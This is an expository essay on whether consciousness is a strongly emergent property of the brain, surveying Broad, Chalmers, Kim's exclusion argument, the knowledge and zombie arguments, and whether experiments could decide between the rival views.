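# Is Consciousness a Strongly Emergent Property of the Brain? The Arguments and the Possible Tests

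## What strong emergence says about consciousness, and the views it opposes

Strong emergence, applied to consciousness, is the view that the felt qualities of experience are new basic features of nature. They appear when neurons are organised in a certain way, on this view, and nobody could deduce them, even in principle, from facts about the neurons. Opponents hold that felt qualities are nothing over and above what neurons are and do. Philosophers have argued over versions of the idea since the nineteenth century. It also matters to physicists and neuroscientists because, on some versions, neurons behave in ways nobody would expect from ordinary physics and chemistry.

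When a person with ordinary colour vision looks at a ripe tomato, light from it reaches the retina, where pigments in the cone cells absorb it. The light excites long-wavelength cones more than medium-wavelength cones. Nerve cells in the retina compare the two responses and send the result through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex. Activity then spreads to areas where many cells respond selectively to colour, and on to regions involved in speech and movement, so that the person can say "red" or reach for the tomato. Each step consists of molecules changing shape and electrical charge crossing membranes.

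The viewer also sees red. The tomato looks a particular way to her, different from how a lime looks. That look is a felt quality, which is what an experience is like for whoever has it. The hurt of a pain is another example. Philosophers also call a felt quality a "phenomenal quality" or "quale" (plural "qualia"). Something about the viewer evidently determines which quality she has, since damage to the cones or the cortex can alter or abolish it. The dispute is over whether her neural structure (the arrangement, connections and activity of her neurons) is enough to determine the quality, or whether a further law of nature is needed to connect that structure to the look of red.

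### Weak and strong emergence

Scientists and philosophers use the word "emergence" for two different ideas, which David Chalmers distinguishes in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). A large-scale phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern its parts. His main example comes from cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off in steps according to a fixed rule. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are. The rule only determines whether each cell is on or off, yet a five-cell pattern called the glider reappears every four steps one square further along the diagonal. Few people would guess this from the rule, but anyone can derive it by applying the rule step by step on squared paper.

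Surprise is a loose standard because it depends on the observer, and Chalmers himself remarks that this sort of emergence is partly psychological. Mark Bedau proposed a stricter standard in 1997. As Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong describe it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, a state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the behaviour of the parts, but only by simulating that behaviour step by step. On either standard, the large-scale feature follows from the parts and their laws alone.

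A phenomenon is strongly emergent, in Chalmers's definition, if truths about it "are not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. If some truth could not be deduced from every fact about particles and fields together with all the laws of physics, the list of basic laws would be incomplete. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and he supports this with two contentious arguments. In the first, a colour-blind scientist knows every physical fact about brains but still cannot work out what red looks like. The second is that a world physically identical to ours but without experience seems coherent.

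Chalmers does not extend the claim to chemistry or biology. Even if chemists never derive all their laws from physics, he argues, an imaginary being that knew where every atom was at every moment could work out which molecules existed, and from those which cells and animals. He denies that felt qualities, such as the look of red, could be worked out from the small-scale facts in this way.

*Emergence* (Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind, 2013), which draws on the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, describes deducing a property by first defining it by its causes and effects, then finding a physical property that has those causes and effects and explaining how. Water's cohesiveness is an example. Water boils at 100°C, while hydrogen sulphide, a chemically similar compound, boils at about −60°C. If cohesiveness just means having parts that attract one another, then the water molecule's shape, which leaves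 it with a positive and a negative end, explains the difference through ordinary electrical attraction, and nothing about cohesiveness is left unexplained.

With the look of red, the deduction could fail at either step. The first step fails if the look is more than its causes and effects, because a definition such as "the state that ripe tomatoes bring about and that makes people say 'red'" then leaves out the main thing. The second step fails if the look has effects that no physical property of the brain produces. These two failures are independent and lead to quite different theories of the brain.

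### Broad's criterion and the laws between levels

Strong emergence predates the modern debate about consciousness and began largely in disputes about chemistry and life. Mechanists held that physics and chemistry completely explain a living body, while vitalists added a directing principle, the entelechy, that dead matter lacks. The British emergentists wanted a position in between, with no added ingredient but with new properties at new levels of organisation. John Stuart Mill prepared the ground in 1843 by contrasting forces, whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, with chemical reactions, whose products are not such a sum. George Henry Lewes supplied the term "emergent" in 1875. In 1920, Samuel Alexander held that a perfect calculator could predict from physics where all matter would go, but not the new qualities that came with it, though he denied that those qualities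 had no effects. O'Connor and Wong doubt that these claims are coherent together. The biologist C. Lloyd Morgan went further in 1923. According to the encyclopedia article *Emergence*, he thought that new properties alter the "manner of go" of lower-level events.

The English philosopher C. D. Broad gave the most exact statement of the idea in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). The characteristic properties of a whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with a different arrangement. Broad included other wholes because knowledge of parts in isolation is never enough. Even for two taps that fill a tank, one also needs a rule for combining their effects, and people learn such rules from other cases. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict from its parts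 what it will do, because springs and wheels obey the same mechanics everywhere. But so far as Broad could tell in 1925, no study of silver, chlorine or their other compounds would reveal the properties of silver chloride, so a chemist had to examine a sample.

Broad nevertheless thought the properties of silver chloride were "completely determined" by those of its elements. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in that way, the same properties appear, and nothing else has them. He therefore distinguished whether the parts determine the properties of the whole from whether anyone could work out those properties beforehand. On his account, a trans-ordinal law connects the levels. This is a basic law that wholes with certain parts in a certain arrangement have a certain property. One must observe an actual instance to discover such a law, but it is then as useful for prediction and control as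 any other.

Broad accepted that an apparently emergent property in chemistry or biology might only reflect ignorance of microscopic structure or weakness at mathematics, and quantum mechanics soon made his chemical examples much less convincing. He did not think ignorance or weak mathematics could explain the apparent emergence of colours and smells. Even if tomatoes are not really red, he argued, a complete account of the world must include events such as "seeming red to me" and the laws that link them to movements of particles, now usually called psychophysical laws. He also argued that even a "mathematical archangel" with perfect knowledge of the ammonia molecule could not predict how ammonia smells.

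Broad's argument for colour compares it with motion. Anyone can describe a movement that nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but he thought nobody could form the idea of sky-blue without having seen it. This goes too far for single shades, because a person who has seen the neighbouring blues can perhaps imagine the missing one, as Hume suggested in the eighteenth century. The argument is much harder to reject for colour as a whole. Broad accepted that it requires at least one irreducible law for each basic kind of sensory quality, which makes nature far less unified than physics might lead one to hope.

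### What a copy of the brain would experience

Suppose a machine copied the viewer atom for atom as she looked at the tomato, and put the copy in front of an identical one. Opponents of strong emergence expect the copy to see red, and so do most of its defenders. Chalmers finds it plausible that duplicating a person's brain state would duplicate the state of consciousness, and Broad's phrase "completely determined" suggests the same. Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, lists a lawful link of this kind among the assumptions that accounts of emergence typically share. On this assumption, if a base feature brings an emergent feature with it once, it always will wherever the laws of nature are like ours. Evidence that experience varies with the brain, even in fine detail, therefore counts only against views on which experience can vary independently of the brain, and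 not against strong emergence in its usual form.

Philosophers call this relation supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives the example of a square, whose area cannot change unless the length of its sides does. The dependence runs both ways in that case, but between experience and the brain it presumably runs only one way, since two slightly different brains might well share the same experience of red.

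Emergentists and their opponents part company over why the copy sees red. On the structure-fixed view, a felt quality is identical with some neural structure, or consists wholly in that structure or in the organisation it carries. A perfect copy of the brain that lacked the look of red would then be impossible in the way that a square with two-metre sides and an area of five square metres is impossible. No law of nature has to rule it out, because nothing is left that could vary. This is supervenience with logical necessity. (Many philosophers prefer "metaphysical necessity", for a reason that will appear shortly.)

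Strong emergentists hold that experience supervenes on the brain with natural necessity only. The copy sees red because our universe has a psychophysical law that brains in that state have that experience. In a universe with the same particles and physics but without that law, an exact copy might see nothing. The *Sage Encyclopaedia* entry illustrates the view by supposing that God had created all the physical things and made all the laws of physics true. On the emergentist view, God would still have to make the laws that connect brains to minds, whereas on the structure-fixed view nothing more would be needed.

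The two sides differ over the word "necessarily" in Kim's definition of supervenience. Applied to experience, the definition is that if anyone has an experience E, that person's brain is in some state B such that, *necessarily*, anyone whose brain is in B has E. On the structure-fixed view, "necessarily" means "under any laws whatever", while on the strong emergence view it means "under the laws of nature that actually hold".

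This contrast has two complications. First, some defenders of the structure-fixed view concede that nobody could deduce the look of red from neuroscience. They attribute this to the special way people think about their own experiences, and compare it to the case of Lois Lane, who has two concepts of one man and so fails to work out that Clark Kent is Superman. These philosophers accept Chalmers's premise about deduction but reject his conclusion about new laws, which is why they speak of metaphysical rather than logical necessity. Second, some philosophers think the laws of nature could not have been different, a point O'Connor raises in his 2020 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. For them, natural necessity is the strongest kind of necessity, so the contrast disappears. In both cases, the two sides still disagree about whether nature contains a basic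 law linking brains to experience, in addition to the laws that govern the brain's parts.

### Whether felt qualities do anything

Such a law would leave open whether the look of red affects the neurons. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities, which are new basic features, from emergent behaviour, in which the parts do things that their own laws would not lead one to expect. Consciousness could involve emergent qualities without emergent behaviour. On this view, called epiphenomenal strong emergence, the brain produces the look of red, but the look has no effects. The viewer reaches for the tomato because of her neurons alone. The view respects causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, so it does not conflict with physics. But it has the awkward consequence that when the viewer says "that looks red to me", the look plays no part in causing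 the remark.

According to interactive strong emergence, felt qualities are new and also change what neurons do. Such an influence of a whole on its parts is called downward causation if the parts' own laws do not already include it. If this view is right, adding up the contributions of individual neurons would give some wrong answers about the brain's behaviour, and causal closure would be false. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in downward causation but does not know whether it occurs. He thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find it.

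Writers differ on whether the epiphenomenal version counts as strong emergence. Chalmers includes it because he defines strong emergence by what can be deduced from lower-level facts, not by causal influence. Wilson sets it aside and requires emergent features to make a causal difference of their own. The *Sage Encyclopaedia* entry calls it "weak ontological emergence", which is unrelated to the weak emergence of gliders in the Game of Life.

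In 2005, O'Connor and Wong defended a looser version that breaks with the agreement about copies. They were dissatisfied with the standard picture, in which a brain state and a felt quality occur at the same moment under a basic law. If felt qualities are basic features of nature, they argued, then their regular appearance ought to have causes, and causes come before their effects. On their account, the particles in a brain have latent dispositions to produce felt qualities jointly, and they exercise these dispositions only when organised in the right way. An observer of the early universe, however well informed, would not have known about these dispositions.

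Earlier felt qualities can also help cause later ones, and some of the causes may leave the outcome partly to chance. Suppose two people are physically alike up to a certain moment, when chance gives them different experiences. Their brains might still pass through the same state a little later, while their experiences continue to differ because they depend partly on what each person felt before. The same brain state would then occur with different felt qualities, and no law would be broken. O'Connor thinks the theory allows this and leaves it to observation whether it ever happens.

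The table sets out the four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What fixes the experience | Do neurons behave differently from what their own laws predict? | Can identical brains differ in experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-fixed view | The neural structure alone, because the experience is nothing more than that structure or its organisation | No | No, under any laws of nature |
| Epiphenomenal strong emergence | The neural structure together with a psychophysical law | No | Not in our universe; they could under different laws |
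| Interactive strong emergence | The neural structure together with a psychophysical law | Yes, wherever a felt quality acts on them | Not in our universe; they could under different laws |
| O'Connor and Wong's version | Earlier brain states and earlier experiences, possibly with an element of chance | Yes, since felt qualities have causal powers of their own | Yes, if chance plays a part |

Panpsychists hold that the basic constituents of matter already have some rudimentary form of experience, or something close to it. Like emergentists, they doubt the structure-fixed view, but they deny that experience first appears with brains. They therefore do not have to posit a basic feature of nature that arises abruptly at one level of organisation.

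## Philosophical arguments for and against strong emergence

The usual case for strong emergence rests on two thought experiments, one about a scientist who has never seen colours and one about a person's physical double that feels nothing. The main opponents are physicalists, who hold that everything in nature is physical or made entirely of physical things. The structure-fixed view is physicalism applied to experience.

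### The colour scientist

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published the knowledge argument in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. There she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including how the cones respond to each wavelength, which cells in the cortex then fire and how the throat muscles produce the word "red". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued as follows:

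1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a further fact about colour vision, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

*Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers, 2006) restates this more precisely. Let P be a complete description of the universe in terms of its smallest parts, and let Q be a truth about experience, such as what seeing red is like. If Mary can know P, reason perfectly and still not know Q, then nobody can establish "if P, then Q" by reasoning alone. Chalmers defines strong emergence by this failure of deduction.

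Mary has a partial real-life parallel in the vision scientist Knut Nordby, who was colour-blind, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* mentions. But Nordby, like every real scientist, knew only some of the physical facts, so his case cannot test the argument.

Some physicalists deny that Mary learns a fact. They think she gains an ability to recognise and imagine red, much as someone who has read every book on swimming gains a skill but no new information when they first get into the water. Jackson later became a physicalist. Chalmers disagrees, but in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* he starts by assuming that Mary gains factual knowledge.

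Wilson attacks the other premise. If seeing red is a complex physical state, then what it is like to see red is also a physical fact, and perhaps people can learn it only by being in that state. Physicalists never claimed that books could convey every physical fact, so Mary's physical knowledge may have been incomplete, and Jackson's conclusion does not follow. But Wilson thereby concedes that no description of neurons would tell Mary how red looks. A strong emergentist will reply that Wilson has called the missing fact physical without explaining how it follows from the other physical facts.

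### Zombies

A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is a creature physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience. It processes light from the tomato, says "red" and reaches out, yet the tomato does not look any way to it. Chalmers argues from zombies roughly like this:

1. A world with all the physical facts of ours but no experience is conceivable.
2. If that world is conceivable, it is possible, at least under different laws of nature.
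3. If it is possible, the physical facts alone do not settle whether anyone has experiences.
4. So physicalism is false, and something further settles it. Chalmers thinks this is a set of psychophysical laws.

"Conceivable" here means at least that no amount of reasoning could rule the situation out. Chalmers also describes an inverted world, physically the same as ours, in which some experiences differ, so that tomatoes might look the way limes look to us. Someone who finds zombies incoherent might still accept that the inverted world is coherent. They would then need a further law to explain why red looks the way it does, even if they needed none to explain why there is experience at all.

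Most physicalists who resist the argument reject the step from conceivable to possible. People could once conceive of water that was not H₂O, but such water is impossible. Chalmers, following the American philosopher Saul Kripke, answers that those people were conceiving of something possible, namely another liquid that looks and behaves like water. He thinks the zombie can't be redescribed in a similar way, because a liquid can seem like water without being water, but any state that feels exactly like pain is pain.

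Wilson thinks we should settle what a word such as "pain" refers to by asking which theory best explains the evidence, rather than by asking what we can conceive. If the best theory is that the word refers to a brain state, zombies are impossible, however easily people imagine them. The zombie argument then depends on a comparison of whole theories, which Chalmers had hoped to avoid.

### Two concepts of one property

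The strongest physicalist reply is that Mary does learn something and zombies are conceivable, but this is because of how people think about experience, not because of what experience is. On this view, people have two kinds of concept for the same property, one from neuroscience and the other, a phenomenal concept, from having the experience. Chalmers rejects this reply but calls it perhaps the most attractive option open to a physicalist.

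The phenomenal concept strategy comes in several versions. In 1990, Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts with the ability to recognise things. A hiker can learn to pick out a certain kind of cactus without knowing any botany, while a botanist has a theoretical concept of the same plant. The hiker recognises the cactus by some other property, such as the experience it causes. If phenomenal concepts worked the same way, the physicalist would have a second property to explain. Loar proposed that a person thinking about her own experience recognises it directly, by the felt quality itself, so no second property is involved.

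David Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation. A thought about the look of red contains a sample of that look, roughly as quotation marks contain a word. Other philosophers compare phenomenal concepts to the word "now". Someone could know the date of every event in the history of the universe and still not know what time it is now, but nobody infers that "now" is an extra ingredient of nature. On either account, when Mary sees red she gains a new way to think about a property she already knew under its neural description.

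Chalmers's objection applies to all the versions. Suppose C is the special feature of human thinking. He asks whether one can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks C. If so, C is no easier to deduce from physics than experience was, and the original gap remains. If not, zombies have C as well. But Chalmers holds that a zombie's situation differs from ours, since we know truths about our experiences and a zombie has no experiences to know about, so C cannot explain our situation.

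Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet defend the physicalist reply against Chalmers's dilemma in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. In *Leaving the Dream Behind*, Murillo-Lara (2023) objects that Chalmers is mistaken about why zombies could not share our situation. Whether the reply succeeds depends largely on what the physicalist has to explain. If it is only why people judge that facts about neurons leave out what red looks like, then the physicalist's account of our concepts of experience may be enough, because the same neural processes would lead a zombie to the same judgement. If the physicalist must also explain why human judgements concern real experiences, that account needs the further claim that experiences are brain states, which is the point in dispute.

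Neither side seems able to make the other change its position. Still, the two-concepts reply can succeed without proving physicalism. It only has to describe how Mary could be ignorant even if physicalism is true, and it does that.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The best-known argument against strong emergence concerns causes. Suppose the viewer burns her hand and the pain makes her pull it away. Jaegwon Kim pointed out that six claims about this event, each of them plausible, cannot all be true:

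1. *Dependence.* The pain depends on a neural state that occurs at the same moment, and whenever that neural state occurs, so does the pain.
2. *Reality.* The pain is real.
3. *Efficacy.* The pain causes the hand to move.
4. *Distinctness.* The pain is not the same thing as the neural state.
5. *Closure.* Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
6. *No routine double causes.* Events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a window does when two stones hit it at once.

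Efficacy implies that the pain causes the movement. Closure implies that the movement also has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the neural state on which the pain depends. Distinctness implies that these are two causes. Every movement that a feeling causes would then have two causes, which the last claim rules out. Each theory of consciousness avoids this contradiction by rejecting at least one of the six claims.

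| View | What it rejects | Why the hand moves |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-fixed view, pain identical with the neural state | Distinctness | The neural state, which is the pain, moves it |
| Structure-fixed view, pain wholly made up by the neural state | No routine double causes | Both cause it, harmlessly, because the pain's powers are some of the neural state's own |
| Epiphenomenal strong emergence | Efficacy | The neural state moves it, and the pain does nothing |
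| Interactive strong emergence | Closure | The pain makes a difference that the neurons' own laws leave out |
| O'Connor and Wong's version | Closure, and Dependence in its strict form | Earlier neural states and earlier feelings move it together |

Kim is more sympathetic to emergence than his argument suggests. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) concluded that felt qualities are the most promising candidates for emergent properties, since nobody can define them by their causes and effects without leaving out the feeling itself. But he also concluded that emergent properties would have no effects of their own. Someone who believes in emergent qualities and accepts both conclusions therefore has reason to adopt the epiphenomenal version of emergence.

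Kim also argued against the interactive version without using Closure. If the neural state guarantees the pain by law, and the pain guarantees the movement by law, then the neural state guarantees the movement by law. The neural state therefore seems to be a sufficient cause of the movement. The emergentist cannot treat the pain as a middle link in a causal chain, because the neural state and the pain occur together and, Kim held, one does not cause the other. Baysan (2018), in *Causal emergence and epiphenomenal emergence*, likewise finds it difficult to combine lawful dependence on the brain with new causal powers.

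An emergentist can answer that the neural state guarantees the movement by law only if the laws include the one that produces the pain and the one by which the pain acts. A prediction from the neurons' ordinary laws alone would get the movement wrong, so the pain makes a causal difference. O'Connor and Wong can also reply that, on their theory, neural states cause feelings over time, which allows the causal chain Kim ruled out, from neural state to pain to movement.

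Kim also considered whether downward causation is circular. He thought it was if a pain had to simultaneously cause the neural state it depends on. The problem disappears if the pain affects what the neurons do a moment later, which is all the interactive version needs. The remaining objection to that version is Closure, a claim about how matter behaves that physicists and physiologists have to assess.

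### Whether the new powers belong to the parts

Another objection is that the parts had the supposedly new powers all along. Taylor illustrates this with table salt in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*. Broad thought that salt's solubility in water was emergent because nobody could deduce it from sodium and chlorine separately. But sodium has the property of forming a soluble compound when it combines with chlorine. If we count that property among the facts about sodium, salt's solubility follows. Similarly, neurons in the viewer's cortex have the property of producing the look of red when they are joined with others in the right arrangement. If we count that property among the facts about neurons, the look of red follows from the parts and is not emergent. Excluding it seems arbitrary unless there is a reason other than rescuing emergence.

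Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson gave four replies in 2017. First, the felt quality has the new power directly, while the neural state has it only indirectly, by producing that quality, much as earlier causes in a chain are less direct than later ones. Second, saying what neurons would do in combination does not credit them with a substantial power. Third, they suggest that the power might belong to a new object and not to the neurons. Fourth, Wilson ties powers to the basic forces or interactions behind them, as a magnet attracts pins because of electromagnetism and not gravity. On this view, neurons would have the new power only relative to a list of interactions that included a new one, not relative to those that physicists already recognise.

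Taylor is not persuaded by the comparison with a chain. In a chain, time makes one cause more direct than another, but the neural state and the felt quality occur together, and it is unclear what could take the place of time. Taylor recommends a more modest notion of emergence, on which calling a property emergent means only that a certain explanation is unavailable. Dosanjh (2020), in *Emergent Causal Laws and Physical Laws*, describes the related difficulty that a broad enough list of physical things can include any emergent property, which makes physicalism and strong emergence hard to tell apart.

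Wilson's appeal to interactions seems the best of the four replies because it doesn't depend on what has the power. Suppose scientists calculated what neurons should do from forces measured elsewhere, and the neurons did something else whenever the person was in pain. That would be a discovery about nature whether one attributed the difference to the pain or, as the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker would, to powers that lie latent in the parts until they join the right kind of whole. The objection therefore challenges how emergentists describe their view, but it does not show that the view is empty.

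### Whether brute emergence makes sense

In *Realistic Monism*, Strawson argues that experience could not arise from wholly unfeeling matter. A single water molecule is not liquid, but it is easy to understand how molecules that slide past one another make up a liquid, since molecules and liquids both have shapes and movements. Strawson sees nothing comparable that explains how unfeeling particles could produce a feeling. If this could happen for no reason, he thinks, anything could come from anything. He therefore favours panpsychism.

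The usual reply is that basic laws never have explanations. When existing laws proved insufficient, as with electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, physicists added new ones without first requiring them to make intuitive sense. A psychophysical law could be added in the same way.

The comparison is imperfect, since the established laws of physics relate a few simple quantities, while a psychophysical law would apply only to certain very complicated arrangements of matter, which it would have to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related worry that there is no exact answer to which atoms belong to a given brain, and that it is doubtful a basic law would refer to anything so vague. Some philosophers conclude that emergent feelings must belong to a separate, non-physical mind that the brain produces, though O'Connor has argued against this. These points make psychophysical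 laws look odd and complicated, which counts against them when people compare theories for simplicity, but they do not make the laws unintelligible.

The British philosopher Philip Goff argues in a response to Strawson that panpsychism has a similar problem. If every particle in the viewer's brain has its own tiny experience, panpsychists must explain how these combine into her one experience of a tomato. Goff thinks this combination is arguably just as unintelligible as the emergence of feeling from unfeeling matter.

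### Talk about experience that experience does not cause

Epiphenomenal strong emergence respects Closure, but it implies that the look of red plays no part in causing a viewer to say that a tomato looks red. Her zombie twin would say the same thing because of the same neural processes. The zombie would also deny being a zombie, and a zombie Jackson would publish the knowledge argument. The emergent qualities would therefore have played no part in producing the case for them. In 1920, Samuel Alexander mocked the view for positing something "kept for show" that has no effects.

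Defenders reply that having an experience already puts a person in touch with it, so she does not know about it through a chain of effects, as she knows about a distant fire. Chalmers adds that a belief about one's present experience contains that experience as a part, so the viewer's belief differs from anything in the zombie, even though the two say the same words. This may justify her belief, but it does not make the look of red part of the reason she speaks.

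Epiphenomenalism does not imply that reports of experience are unreliable. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but it is a good sign of one because low air pressure causes both. Similarly, one neural state could produce both the experience of red and the report of it. The match between them would depend on the psychophysical laws, and an epiphenomenalist has no explanation for why those laws pair experiences with fitting reports, a difficulty related to William James's evolutionary argument. Wilson avoids the problem because she thinks that differences in how experiences feel make a difference to what they cause, and that a complete account of their causal powers would therefore leave nothing out. Interactive strong emergence avoids it too, if Closure is false.

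### Scientists who think ordinary emergence is enough

Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, argue that consciousness is weakly emergent, like many other features of living things, and differs from them only in its degree of complexity. They describe three levels: life, which appeared about 3.7 billion years ago; nervous systems with reflexes and simple brains, which appeared about 580 million years ago; and consciousness, which appeared between 560 and 520 million years ago in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as the octopus. The special neural features of consciousness include a large number of neurons (perhaps more than 100,000), elaborate sense organs, ordered maps of the body and surroundings, heavy two-way signalling between levels of the nervous system, and signals that mark things as good or bad.

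Feinberg and Mallatt deny that this leaves a scientific gap between brain and experience, though they accept an "experiential" gap between having an experience and observing the brain that has it. In *Neurobiological emergentism*, Feinberg (2025) divides the problem into two questions. The first is why experience is private to its owner, which he illustrates with Broad's archangel and the smell of ammonia. The second is why brain states have the particular feels they do.

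Feinberg and Mallatt's theory accounts fairly well for the privacy of experience. Reading a description of a brain state does not put the reader's brain into that state, so no new law of nature is needed to explain why Mary cannot see red by studying. But the deducibility argument is about the feels themselves. Their formula is that life plus the special neural features gives rise to consciousness, and a strong emergentist can accept this and regard the "gives rise to" as a psychophysical law. To answer the argument, Feinberg and Mallatt would have to explain how the smell of ammonia follows from maps, feedback and signals of good and bad, as the pumping of a heart follows from the contraction of its muscle cells, and they have not done so. Their list of neural features could still be correct, and would then help to identify which brains have experiences, whether or not consciousness is strongly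 emergent.

### What philosophers and scientists believe

Philosophers are divided. About 1,800 responded to the 2020 PhilPapers survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers. Some 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32% non-physicalism. On consciousness, 33% favoured functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, and 13% favoured identifying experiences with brain states. Dualism, on which experience is something over and above the physical, was favoured by 22%, and panpsychism by about 8%. Asked about zombies, 37% thought them conceivable but impossible, as the two-concepts reply holds, while 24% thought them possible and 16% inconceivable.

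Jolien Francken and colleagues (2022), in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state of consciousness science*, questioned 166 researchers at two consciousness conferences. About two thirds thought that machines definitely or probably could be conscious. This result doesn't favour the structure-fixed view over Chalmers's, because Chalmers also thinks machines could be conscious. He thinks the psychophysical laws depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of.

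These figures are weak evidence about which view is true. No option in the PhilPapers survey corresponds to strong emergence, and "dualism" covers believers in immaterial souls as well as followers of Broad. More importantly, the respondents formed their opinions largely from the same few arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. Philosophers can also change their views without learning any new fact about the brain, as Jackson did about Mary.

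### What such arguments can and cannot show

Reasoning of this kind is good at showing which claims conflict. Kim's argument shows, without relying on any experiment, that his six claims cannot all be true, but it does not show which of them is false.

Judgements about what nobody could ever deduce are less secure. Mary is imagined as an ideal reasoner with complete knowledge, and we have no such person to ask. Broad may have been right about colours and smells, but he was wrong about silver chloride, which is a reason not to rely on what seems underivable at the time.

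Even if the knowledge and zombie arguments succeed, they do not show that neurons behave in unexpected ways. *Lonergan's Oddly Strong Theory of Emergence* uses the work of the Canadian philosopher Bernard Lonergan to argue that three supposed marks of strong emergence can occur separately: nobody could deduce the feature from the parts, Closure fails, and the feature has new powers. Jackson and Chalmers argue only for the first, which could hold even if neurons always obey their ordinary laws.

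## Why some versions cannot be told apart by any experiment

If neurons always obey their ordinary laws, the interactive version of strong emergence is false, but the structure-fixed view and the epiphenomenal version could both still be true. There is a short argument that no experiment could then decide between them.

### From events to records

Kleiner and Hartmann (2023), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, start from the fact that scientists must store or transmit a result before they can analyse it. A hard disk stores data in tiny magnetic regions, each magnetised in one of two directions. Two disks cannot hold different data unless at least one region differs, so the state of the regions determines the data. In the same way, ink determines what is on a page, and sound waves determine which word a listener hears. Even the cable behind a button stores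 a result briefly while the signal passes through it. The same applies to introspection, because other scientists can use what a person notices about her own experience only after she has said it or written it down.

Suppose a volunteer presses a left-hand button when a patch of light looks red and a right-hand button when it looks green, while electrodes on her scalp record voltages. When a red patch appears, cells in her retina respond, activity spreads through her cortex, a muscle contracts to press the left-hand button, and a computer writes "left" to its disk. The look of red is part of this chain on the structure-fixed view, while on the epiphenomenal view it accompanies the chain without affecting it. The firing, the voltages, the finger movement and the file on the disk are the same on both views. A long interview about the exact shade would not help, since her answers consist of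 movements of the tongue and throat, which would also be the same.

Let P be the set of all physical events as a complete natural science would describe them, and let P₁ and P₂ be the sets of physical events implied by two theories of consciousness, respectively. Let d be the function that maps a set of events to the results an experiment's recording device could hold if those events occurred.

1. Neither theory alters or adds to the scientific account of physical events, so P₁ and P₂ both lie within P.
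2. Both theories accept that the recording device exists, so P₁ and P₂ both include the events that fix its record.
3. The record depends only on those events, so d(P₁) = d(P) = d(P₂).
4. The results possible under the first theory are therefore exactly those possible under the second, and this holds for every experiment.

The function gives a set of possible results because physical laws may be partly random. If the laws assign probabilities to the results, those probabilities are the same in both theories.

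Step 1 states the closure assumption without mentioning causes. *Causal Stance* (2026) and *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) argue that physical laws relate states at different times without specifying that one causes the other, so "physical causal closure" has no defined meaning within physics. That may be a problem for Kim's exclusion argument, but it does not affect the argument here, which requires only that the two theories agree about which physical events occur.

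Kleiner and Hartmann's argument establishes that data cannot separate two theories that agree about every physical event and disagree only about whether a felt quality is a brain state or a further thing that accompanies it. The structure-fixed view and epiphenomenal strong emergence are such a pair. But Kleiner and Hartmann go too far when they conclude that closure is "unscientific" and that researchers must abandon it. Theories that accept closure can still be wrong about the brain, and Kleiner and Hartmann themselves allow that experiments may show that a theory is wrong about physical events. If a theory implies a burst of activity in the frontal lobes whenever someone consciously sees a patch, and recordings show no burst, the recordings count against the theory. Nor is closure false just because its truth would be inconvenient for experimenters.

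### Temperature and the trust in reports

Theories about how temperature relates to molecular motion are an apparent counterexample, since physicists can test them. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that this is possible because physicists can measure the two separately, the temperature with a thermometer and the motion by other means. In consciousness research, by contrast, the physical state of the brain determines both the recordings and the reports. Kleiner and Hartmann add that a different theory of temperature would imply a different statistical distribution of molecular states, and so different physical events.

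These replies explain why rival theories of temperature usually differ in ways that can be tested. But it is easy to invent one that nobody could test. Suppose someone claimed that a gas of fast molecules also has a "true hotness", which always accompanies the motion and has no effect on anything, including thermometers. No experiment could refute this, and physicists ignore such ideas because they have no reason to believe them. Felt qualities are different because everyone is familiar with them, and the Mary and zombie arguments are meant to show that they are something over and above the brain.

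Researchers who use volunteers' reports to tell these versions apart normally assume that the volunteers describe their experiences more or less correctly. If a theory implies that a volunteer saw nothing on a trial where she reported red, the recorded data refute the theory only when combined with this assumption, because she might have been mistaken.

The *unfolding argument*, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019, shows how much depends on this assumption. They criticized integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts jointly constrain one another's past and future states. A network with feedback loops can have some of this integrated information, while a network in which signals only travel forwards has none. Yet for any network with loops, one can build a loop-free network, usually much larger, that gives the same outputs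 for the same inputs.

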